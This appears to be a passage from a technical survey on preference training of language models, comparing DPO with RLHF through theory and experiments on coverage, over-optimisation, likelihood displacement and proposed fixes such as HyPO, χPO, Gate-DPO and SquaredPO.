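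RLHF would fail on the same example if its reward model could give y₃ an unlimited score. Song and colleagues exclude this by assuming that every learned score lies between −R and R, since developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. The policy that maximises the penalised objective must do at least as well as the reference policy, so its KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β, and local coverage is enough. If the learned reward has an average squared error of ε on the reference policy's outputs, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

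C_global · √ε for DPO

C_local · √ε for RLHF

C_local is never larger than C_global, so the guarantee for RLHF is at least as good, but it can still be very weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20. For a policy that gives half its probability to one output, a divergence of 20 allows a ratio of up to about e⁴⁰, or 2 × 10¹⁷.

The comparison also depends on assuming bounded rewards for RLHF but not for DPO. Song and colleagues defend this by arguing that DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit, whereas an explicit reward is easy to clip. They also show that if DPO discarded every policy beyond the same KL limit, it would have the same kind of guarantee as RLHF.

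*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) is more favourable to offline methods. It proves that minimising a DPO-style loss can bring a policy close to a benchmark policy even if the data cover only the benchmark's outputs. For DPO on Bradley-Terry preferences, the benchmark is the solution of the KL-penalised problem. The two results are compatible because the paper assumes that all log-probabilities stay within a fixed range, which excludes outputs with zero reference probability. It treats early stopping as one way to restrict the policy. The bound gets worse as the loss gets flatter, and DPO's logistic loss becomes exponentially flatter as the log-ratio gaps widen.

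### When moving to unseen outputs helps

When the recorded outputs lose probability, it may go to better ones. Song and colleagues give an example in which a linear model represents y₂ as an even mixture of y₁ and y₃. If the rewards are 1 for y₁, 5.5 for y₂ and 10 for y₃, comparisons between y₁ and y₂ are enough to infer that y₃ is better still. (The paper prints the two reward weights in the opposite order, which would make y₃ the worst output.) With a uniform reference policy and β = 10, the optimal policy lowers the probabilities of the recorded outputs y₁ and y₂ from 0.33 each to 0.20 and 0.31, and raises that of y₃ from 0.33 to 0.49.

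The same pattern appeared in a simulation of 100 responses with 16 features each. The preference pairs covered 50 of the responses, but not the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning still made the best response more likely. In this setting the data need to cover only the features, which is a much weaker requirement than global coverage, where the data must cover every output.

Song and colleagues got a different result when they removed the shared features. They simulated 500 independent responses, with preference pairs covering half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half, although the data contained no information about their quality. Equal and opposite gradient steps from a uniform start would have lowered that average, so some other detail of the set-up must have contributed to the rise.

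### Adding a penalty on fresh outputs

Song and colleagues propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which restores the part of RLHF that their theory identifies as missing. It minimises

DPO loss + λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

At each step, HyPO samples answers from the policy for some of the prompts and uses them to estimate the KL divergence. These answers need no labels, so the method doesn't require a reward model or critic, but generating them takes extra computation.

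On Reddit summarisation with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 42.2% for DPO and 46.4% for HyPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 8.10 on MT-Bench before preference training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO, so the penalty prevented a loss but produced no gain. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%.

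HyPO still did worse than PPO on summarisation. Song and colleagues say their theory may therefore not account for all the benefits of online RLHF, and suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

### A stronger penalty than KL

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak in both DPO and RLHF. At β = 0.1, the penalty still allows the 22,000-fold increase in probability mentioned earlier for one unit of reward, even when an output is so rare in the data that its estimated reward is little more than a guess.

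Their remedy adds the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of

(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) − 1)²

over outputs from the reference policy. Squaring the ratio makes large increases in probability much more expensive than taking its logarithm does. The chi-squared divergence also measures the relevant risk. Huang and colleagues prove that when a reward model has an average squared error of ε on the reference policy's outputs, its average error on another policy's outputs is at most proportional to √((1 + χ²) · ε), where χ² is the divergence between the two policies.

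Penalising the sum of the two divergences and repeating the DPO derivation gives a method that Huang and colleagues call χPO. Its loss is almost the same as DPO's, except that it replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), and clips very large margins. If rewards range from 0 to R, χPO's optimal policy can multiply a reference probability by at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11, compared with about 22,000 for DPO.

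One example in the χPO paper has four outputs. With 100 preference pairs, the reference policy produces A half the time, B and C 0.5% of the time each, and D otherwise. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The learner knows these rewards, except that it cannot tell whether B or C is worth 1. There is a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data, in which case the fitted reward may favour C. If it does, DPO at β = 0.1 gives C a probability of 0.60 and earns an average true reward of 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. With the same mistaken reward, χPO gives C a probability of 0.03 and earns 0.47.

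A larger β helps DPO here, and at β = 0.2 DPO gives C a probability of only 0.10. But Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which, for every β, the policy either follows the wrong reward too closely or stays too close to the reference policy. Adding an SFT term to DPO, as several groups have proposed, also fails in that case. None of this is evidence for RLHF over DPO, because a KL-penalised policy with the same reward model would be identical to DPO's.

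Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if coverage is poor elsewhere. Barla and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for PEPO, but only in the tabular setting. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already given such a guarantee for an algorithm that discounts uncertain rewards, but Song and colleagues consider that algorithm too computationally demanding for language models. χPO requires little computation, but its bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and the best β depends on quantities that nobody can observe in advance.

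### Quality rises and then falls

A policy that moves steadily away from the outputs its training data describe should improve at first and later deteriorate, which is called over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in RLHF with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They used the gold-standard model to label data for a second reward model, then tracked the gold-standard score while optimising against the second model. They found that optimising too hard against the imperfect second model could reduce true quality, as measured by the gold-standard score.

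DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak KL penalty often reached their highest win rate after a quarter of the first epoch, too early for repeated passes over the same pairs to be the cause.

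A formula that Gao and colleagues had developed for RLHF described the curve well:

quality ≈ d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

The constants a and b depend on the model and data, and the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the formula's fit is weak evidence about the mechanism.

The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Agarwal and colleagues saw a sharper contrast when they trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the same task. DPO's win rate peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO's stayed near its peak. By the end, the average log-ratio gap was about 73 for DPO and 5 for IPO. These results support Azar and colleagues' case for a finite target more strongly than the comparison by Tang and colleagues, who found similar peaks for all losses after tuning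 β separately for each. IPO may therefore lose less performance from long training or a badly chosen β, without reaching a higher peak.

Standard measures of training progress did not reveal the decline. For a given model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and either the training loss or how accurately the implicit reward ranked preference pairs.

### Better at ranking pairs, worse at writing answers

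In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same disconnect in a newer model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF with various values of β and used GPT-5.2 to compare its answers with the SFT model's. As the KL divergence increased, DPO's accuracy on held-out human comparisons kept improving, while its win rate peaked and then fell. Ordinary overfitting would have reduced held-out accuracy too. The policy generalised to new pairs from the same source, but this did not carry over to the answers it wrote.

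A further test compared the implicit reward's rankings with GPT-5.2's on pairs of answers that the current policy had just written. The two agreed on 60.3% of pairs a fifth of the way through training and on 54.6% at the end of the epoch, not far above chance.

For comparison, He and colleagues ran RLHF with GRPO. The reward model's score and the win rate rose together over the whole range they tested, so this version of RLHF did not show DPO's decline. At comparable, low KL divergences from the reference policy, however, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO. They attribute this to DPO learning directly from human labels, whereas RLHF also inherits the reward model's errors.

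DPO still did best in the runs used to compare computation. It finished with a win rate of 84.4%, against 81.6% for GRPO and 79.8% for PPO, so the theoretical advantage of online RLHF does not guarantee a better model in practice. DPO also used about 61% as much computation as GRPO. Its win rate had peaked at 84.7%, which means that with a well-chosen β, over-optimisation reduced DPO's win rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

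RLHF and other online methods had a different problem at high KL divergence, where their policies' implicit rewards ranked fewer than half of the held-out human pairs correctly. He and colleagues interpret this as exploitation of the reward model. The low accuracy is weaker evidence of exploitation than a falling win rate, since their DPO results show that accuracy on recorded pairs can be a poor guide to the quality of new answers.

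Their method, Ultra-DPO, combines the DPO loss with reinforcement learning on fresh outputs, using the policy's own implicit reward as the score. Write β₁ for the DPO setting and β₂ for the KL penalty on fresh outputs. The added gradient is then

λ (β₁ − β₂) · log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] · ∇ log π(y | x)

averaged over the policy's outputs. When β₂ is larger than β₁, this pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, much as HyPO does. He and colleagues got their best results with β₂ smaller than β₁, which reinforces changes that the policy has already made. On HH-RLHF the win rate rose from 84.3% with DPO to 87.8%. In another comparison on the same data, Ultra-DPO's KL divergence was 47 against 17 for DPO, yet it had the higher win rate. Distance from the reference policy is therefore only a rough indicator of damage, and the direction of the change matters as well.

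Reinforcing the policy's own changes is risky when the implicit reward is barely better than chance on new answers. Training was stable at λ = 0.03. At λ = 0.05, the win rate reached 86.9% and then dropped to 54.9%, and at λ = 0.10 it ended at 2.2%.

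## Why preferred responses can become less likely during training

DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected response in a pair less likely. For example, with β = 0.1, log-ratios of −20 for the preferred response and −60 for the rejected one give a margin of 0.1 × 40 = 4 and a loss of 0.018, which is close to its minimum of zero. Yet the policy is about 500 million times less likely than the reference policy to write the preferred response.

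Factors this large arise partly because responses are long. If the preferred response has 200 tokens, a log-ratio of −20 means that each token has lost about 10% of its probability on average. How much this matters depends on which outputs gain the lost probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. They call displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred response, and catastrophic if those outputs are much worse.

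One argument, which *MaPPO* (2025) attributes to Rafailov and colleagues, suggests that some displacement is inevitable. The log-ratio averaged over outputs drawn from the reference policy equals −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is never positive. If developers have run SFT on the preferred responses, the reference policy's outputs resemble those responses, so the average log-ratio of the preferred responses should be negative too. But the resemblance is only approximate, and Razin and colleagues found datasets on which DPO made the preferred responses more likely.

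### Pairs that the model represents similarly

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the way a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector h, its internal representation. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector w(z), and its score is the dot product w(z) · h. Suppose each response is a single token and training changes only h. Each DPO step then moves h in the direction w(y⁺) − w(y⁻), so the score of any token z changes in proportion to

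w(z) · [w(y⁺) − w(y⁻)]

If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the difference between them may point somewhere unexpected.

In a made-up example, the vectors are single numbers, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Never", which is a more emphatic "No". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes h in the direction 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is towards "Yes". Moving h by −2 changes the scores by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". If the probabilities started at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, they become 0.87, 0.13 and 0.006. "No" is now 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, so the loss has fallen, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

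Razin and colleagues observed this reversal in real models. In each run, they trained the model on a single question about whether it agreed with a statement, with one pair of one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

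These figures are the largest falls between any two steps of a 100-step run. The reversals of meaning were temporary. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained 0.40 after five steps, but by step 100 the gains were instead in variants of "No", such as the same word with a space before it. In the Llama runs, "Sure" ended up more likely than at the start. IPO produced a similar collapse for some pairs and almost no displacement for others.

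For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal representations at every token of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The log-probability of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested that it would. The raw CHES score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer, so they adjusted it for length before using it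 to filter data.

### A model trained to refuse that refuses less

In their main experiment, they tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 training prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

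After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For example, Llama 3 originally gave two nearly identical refusals to a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after being trained to prefer one refusal to the other.

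This failure occurred on the prompts used for training, so a change in prompts cannot explain it. When both answers in a pair were refusals, the pair contained no information about harmful answers, and the probability they lost went to an output that nobody had compared. Poor coverage permits this kind of response shift, and sampling the pairs from the model being trained did not prevent it. However, the training was fairly aggressive, because Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell.

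They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, or about 18 pairs. Most of the removed pairs had two refusals or two non-refusals. DPO on the remaining pairs avoided the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

Filtering discards anything the model could have learned from the similar pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ComPO, a method that uses these pairs. ComPO makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each change raises the preferred response's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's. It combines these yes-or-no results into an update, without following the gradient of a preference loss on those pairs. Chen and colleagues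 report better results than existing direct methods on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

### Pushing down a response that is already unlikely

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a different explanation, which does not require the preferred and rejected responses to be similar. A training step that reduces the log-probability of a token y⁻ in the rejected response changes the scores of all tokens. With step size η, the score of y⁻ falls by η(1 − p(y⁻)) and the score of every other token z rises by η · p(z), so the most likely of the other tokens gains the most.

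Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.099 and 0.001. The table shows the effect of one step with η = 1, first against the least likely token and then against the most likely.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.799 | 0.594 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

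Pushing down D frees less than 0.001 of probability, but A gains 0.1, almost all of it from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If B were the preferred response, the step against D would have made it less likely. Pushing down A does the opposite, spreading its probability among the alternatives.

DPO pushes the preferred response up while pushing the rejected one down. If both responses are single tokens, the effects of the two pushes on every other token's score cancel exactly. Longer responses diverge after a few tokens, so the two pushes then act on different next-token distributions and no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing becomes more complicated in this case.

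Researchers tested for this effect in small Pythia and Qwen models trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the preferred response. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. A model that puts this much probability on its most likely tokens may start to repeat itself, whether or not those tokens make a good answer.

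Squeezing is not unique to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that GRPO and methods for making models forget information also lower the probability of some outputs. But GRPO does this to answers the policy has just sampled, which are seldom as improbable as a rejected response written by another model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same problem in models that process images and text. When the model already ranks the rejected response correctly (an "easy negative"), the loss is small, but the push against that response can remain large and noisy.

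Ren and Sutherland address this by including the rejected responses in SFT, so that these responses are no longer improbable when DPO begins. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse, with a win rate of 47% against the usual pipeline. After four epochs of DPO, its win rate was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

### The rejected response's faster fall

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, analyse the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred response, π(y⁺), and the rejected response, π(y⁻). The gradient for the rejected response is π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) times as large as the gradient for the preferred one, so if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.002, it is 100 times as large. As π(y⁻) approaches zero, the gradient for the preferred response vanishes. Yan and colleagues argue that DPO then does little except suppress the rejected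 response. The preferred response often shares tokens and phrasing with the rejected one, so its probability falls too, and the probability lost by both spreads to responses outside the data.

The hundredfold ratio comes from measuring changes in probability instead of log-probability. A given change in the model's weights moves a small probability by a proportionally small amount, which cancels the ratio. In log-probabilities, the loss pushes the preferred response up and the rejected response down by equal amounts. Even so, once the margin between them is wide, the loss does almost nothing to restore the probability of a preferred response that has become less likely.

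Yan and colleagues also trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses became more likely at first, but later their probability fell along with that of the rejected ones, while the unseen responses became more likely. The effect was mildest when the preferred and rejected responses both started with a probability of 0.12, chosen to represent outputs sampled from the model itself. It was worse when they started at 0.02, chosen to represent text from another source. Yan and colleagues designed this model to amplify the effect, so the size of the effect here is a poor guide to its size in real training.

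In all three accounts, the lost probability goes to outputs outside the pair, but the accounts differ on which outputs gain it. Razin and colleagues argue that it goes to outputs aligned with the difference between the two responses, Ren and Sutherland that it goes to outputs that were already most likely, and Yan and colleagues that it goes to unseen responses more or less at random. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, report measurements that favour Ren and Sutherland's account in at least one case. When they trained Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.9 and that of unrelated responses by 27.6, while that of the model's most likely tokens rose by 5.9. The drop for preferred responses varied widely between models. It was 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of similar size.

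### When displacement does harm

Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often made models better at following instructions despite displacement, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured how DPO on UltraFeedback changed each token's log-probability in Llama 3.1 8B. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically fell by about 10. A few outlier tokens can therefore account for much of the drop in a response's log-probability. If the policy is only avoiding one unusual word in the recorded response, it may still write an equally good answer in other words.

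The refusal experiment also shows that the size of the fall in the preferred responses' log-probability is a poor guide to harm. Ordinary DPO lowered it by 59 in Gemma and 48 in Llama, and refusal rates dropped. DPO on the filtered pairs still lowered it by 46 and 28, but refusal rates rose. Adding an SFT term raised it by 20 and 29, but improved refusal rates less than filtering did. What the pairs contained mattered more than whether the preferred responses became more or less likely. In most of the original pairs, both answers had the property that the training was meant to teach.

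In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with a very low β of 0.01. The trained model's win rate against the untrained model was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Displacement worsened over the same period. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% became less likely still in each of the next three. The experiment does not establish that either trend caused the other. With such a low β, ordinary over-optimisation could also have made the policy worse.

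### Supporting the preferred response

The most direct remedy is to add a loss term that rewards the preferred response's own likelihood. The simplest version is the SFT term that Razin and colleagues tested, −λ log π(y⁺ | x), where λ sets its strength. This term keeps pushing the preferred response's likelihood up, however high it already is.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. Writing r⁺ and r⁻ for the two log-ratios, its loss is

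−log σ( β [r⁺ − r⁻ − λ · max(0, −r⁺)] )

If r⁺ is positive, the extra term is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. With r⁺ = −20, r⁻ = −60, β = 0.1 and λ = 5, the extra term subtracts 100 from the gap of 40 between r⁺ and r⁻, which raises the loss from 0.018 to 6.0. The policy can therefore no longer reach a low loss by making both responses less likely. Pal and colleagues linked displacement to pairs whose responses differ by only a few edits and so share most of their tokens.

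Im and colleagues argue that supporting the preferred response alone may disturb the unseen ones, and instead try to preserve the combined probability of the pair. They add the penalty

λ · ( log { [p(y⁺) + p(y⁻)] / [p₀(y⁺) + p₀(y⁻)] } )²

Here p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities the policy assigns to a response (the response's probability raised to the power 1/length), and p₀ is the same quantity for the reference policy. In one example, the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and B is preferred to A in the data. The policy can satisfy this preference by moving probability from A to B. C stays at 0.3 as long as the probabilities of A and B still add up to 0.7.

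With this penalty, preferred responses in UltraFeedback kept roughly their original likelihood during DPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. Their method also adjusts the DPO term for length, which could explain part of any improvement over standard DPO. The penalty preserves a per-token average for real responses, so the total probability left for unseen responses can still change.

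### Weakening the push against the rejected response

Mouiche and Bahi instead reduce the rejected response's influence once it has become improbable. Their method, Gate-DPO, uses the loss

−log σ( β [r⁺ − g · r⁻] ), with g = σ(α [s − τ])

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. With their settings of τ = 0.1 and α = 50, the gate g is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1 and 0.08 when s is 0.05. Training treats g as a constant when computing gradients, so the policy cannot lower the loss by manipulating the gate. For log-ratios of −20 and −60 with the gate nearly shut, the loss is about 2.1, and most of the remaining push goes towards raising the preferred response.

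The table shows the changes in log-probability that they measured on Pythia-410M with HH-RLHF.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Ren and Sutherland's remedy partly protected unrelated responses but did not protect the preferred ones. IPO's finite target removed most of the displacement without a gate. Reducing the rejected term on the same schedule for all pairs barely helped, and the preferred responses were still down by 10.6.

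Gate-DPO raised the likelihood of preferred responses in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. The evidence that it also improved the models' answers is much weaker. Judges preferred the gated models' answers 52% to 69% of the time, but each comparison used only 30 prompts, so the margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points.

### Changing the divergence

Pipano and colleagues look for the cause in the KL penalty from which DPO derives. They replace it with a general penalty, the sum over outputs of

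π₀(y | x) · f(t), where t = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

The KL divergence corresponds to f(t) = t log t, where t is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. For a recorded response, that narrower penalty is smallest at t = 1/e, or about 37% of the response's reference probability. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward, an optimal policy lowers both recorded responses to that level or below.

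To avoid this, f must have its minimum at t = 1 or higher. Pipano and colleagues choose f(t) = ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1, and call the resulting method SquaredPO. Its loss is

−log σ( β (log t⁺)/t⁺ − β (log t⁻)/t⁻ )

where t⁺ and t⁻ are the probability ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. Compared with DPO, each log-ratio is divided by its own probability ratio, so the effective β grows as a response becomes less likely. Their condition is necessary but they do not prove it sufficient, and preferred responses still lost some probability in their experiments, though less than with DPO.

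SquaredPO's win rate on Reddit summaries stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% over four epochs, while DPO's fell to 34.7%. But 51% is barely better than the untrained model, probably because SquaredPO's loss nearly vanishes after a small change in the policy, so further training does little to move it in either a good or a bad direction. At β = 0.01, a rejected response with a log-ratio of −5 gives SquaredPO a margin of 7.4 even if the preferred response's probability has not changed, whereas DPO would need a log-ratio gap of about 740 to reach the same margin. After one epoch, the two methods scored almost the same on general chat benchmarks: 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after correcting for length, and 7.92 and 7.93 on MT-Bench.

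## Preference data written by a different model

Developers often train one model on responses that other models wrote. The preference pairs then compare outputs that the policy would rarely produce, so there is a response shift before training begins. Even accurate labels on these pairs provide little information about the policy's own mistakes. The responses also tend to start out improbable, which makes Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect worse.

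In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated the mismatch with 100 possible responses arranged along a line. The policy mostly wrote responses near one point, while people's preferences peaked at another. DPO sometimes pushed hardest on responses far from both points when the pairs were drawn uniformly from the whole line, but it behaved much like a simplified version of PPO when the pairs came from the policy. However, the simulation leaves out the reference policy, and a strong push on a response that the policy almost never writes has little immediate effect on what it does write.

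### Safety training and competitive programming

Xu and colleagues, who proved that DPO's loss has minima that RLHF would never choose, also ran early experiments on this mismatch. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. The table gives the share of safe responses and a helpfulness score measured relative to Beaver, a publicly released model.

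| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Extra SFT on safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Extra SFT, then four rounds of DPO on self-generated responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO after SFT on Alpaca | 99.5% | 1.69 |
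| PPO after the extra SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the rise in safety rate from 55.4% to 71.8% to a smaller distribution shift, since the extra SFT brought the model closer to the preference data. But SFT on safe responses also teaches safety directly. Elsewhere they list an SFT model with a safety rate of 52.1%, which is probably the same model. If so, the better starting point accounts for about 10 of the 16 percentage points.

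Filtering then raised safety to 95.8% without changing the source of the responses. A pair of unsafe responses trains the model to make one of them more likely, so removing such pairs would help even if the model had generated them itself. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe improved safety further but reduced helpfulness, because those pairs were the ones labelled for helpfulness.

A learned reward model labelled the self-generated responses. Safety reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, but both the responses and the source of the labels had changed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. PPO is a closer comparison because it also used a learned reward model. From the same starting model, PPO was equally safe and far more helpful. The difference was smaller on HH-RLHF, where GPT-4 compared PPO with DPO trained on self-generated responses. It preferred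 PPO's answer in 36% of comparisons and DPO's in 28%, and called the rest ties.

The most extreme result came from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, and ten that passed the public tests were then run on hidden tests. The model solved 15.2% of problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. DPO used correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, whereas PPO used test results for programs the model had just written. The two methods therefore differed again in both the source of the programs and the kind of feedback. After one epoch of DPO, the model wrote meaningless code fragments, which may be an extreme case of likelihood displacement.

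DPO still did worse than PPO when it was trained on the model's own programs. It solved 3.2% of problems on CodeContests. On APPS, another programming benchmark, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and labelled them by running tests, so the labels were almost perfect. DPO still lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO reached 44.4%. Some mismatch between the training data and the model remained, because the researchers took the preferred program from the dataset whenever all five samples failed. PPO's success also depended on its configuration, and it scored only 18.0% with small batches and no advantage normalisation.

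### When the reference policy favours the rejected response

A mismatch can also mean that the reference policy is more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods stop being equivalent when this bias is too strong. Let δ be log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x), and let δ₀ be the same quantity for the reference policy. The solution of the RLHF problem satisfies

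δ* = δ₀ + [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] / β

Yang and colleagues point out that DPO implicitly assumes δ* is positive, meaning that the best policy under RLHF is more likely to write the response people prefer than the one they reject. Suppose again that the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one (δ₀ = −6.9), and that the reward difference is 1. With β = 0.1, δ* is 3.1 and the assumption holds. With β = 0.5, δ* is −4.9, and RLHF's best policy is still about 135 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one.

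DPO always pushes δ upwards, but its loss depends on how far δ has risen above δ₀. The loss can therefore fall while δ is still negative, and Yang and colleagues call the region between δ₀ and zero the undesirable solution space. The strength of the push is σ(−β(δ − δ₀)), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as δ rises. With β = 0.1, the strength when δ reaches zero is still 0.33 if δ₀ is −6.9, but only 0.009 if δ₀ is −47. In the second case, training may stall before the policy favours the preferred response.

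Such values are common. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that δ₀ had a standard deviation of 47, while the reward term added only 0.2 on average at β = 0.1. The assumption failed for 45.5% of pairs. That figure probably overstates the problem, because longer responses tend to have lower total probabilities, so a negative δ₀ may mean only that the preferred response is longer. Sampling both responses from the model would not rule out a negative δ₀, because people may prefer the less likely one.

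The claim that DPO and RLHF have different optima also needs qualifying. If the data record how divided people are, the average DPO loss is lowest at δ*, whether δ* is positive or negative. The optima differ when the labels look unanimous. Azar and colleagues described this problem, and it arises for positive δ* too. Yang and colleagues' analysis is more convincing as an explanation of why training from a poor reference policy is slow.

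Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), requires a larger margin from each pair:

−log σ( β(δ − δ₀) − γ [1/π₀(y⁺ | x) + 1/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where γ sets the size of the extra margin. The push stays strong for longer, especially when the reference policy finds both responses unlikely. (For a whole response, 1/π₀ is astronomically large, so any practical implementation has to rescale it.)

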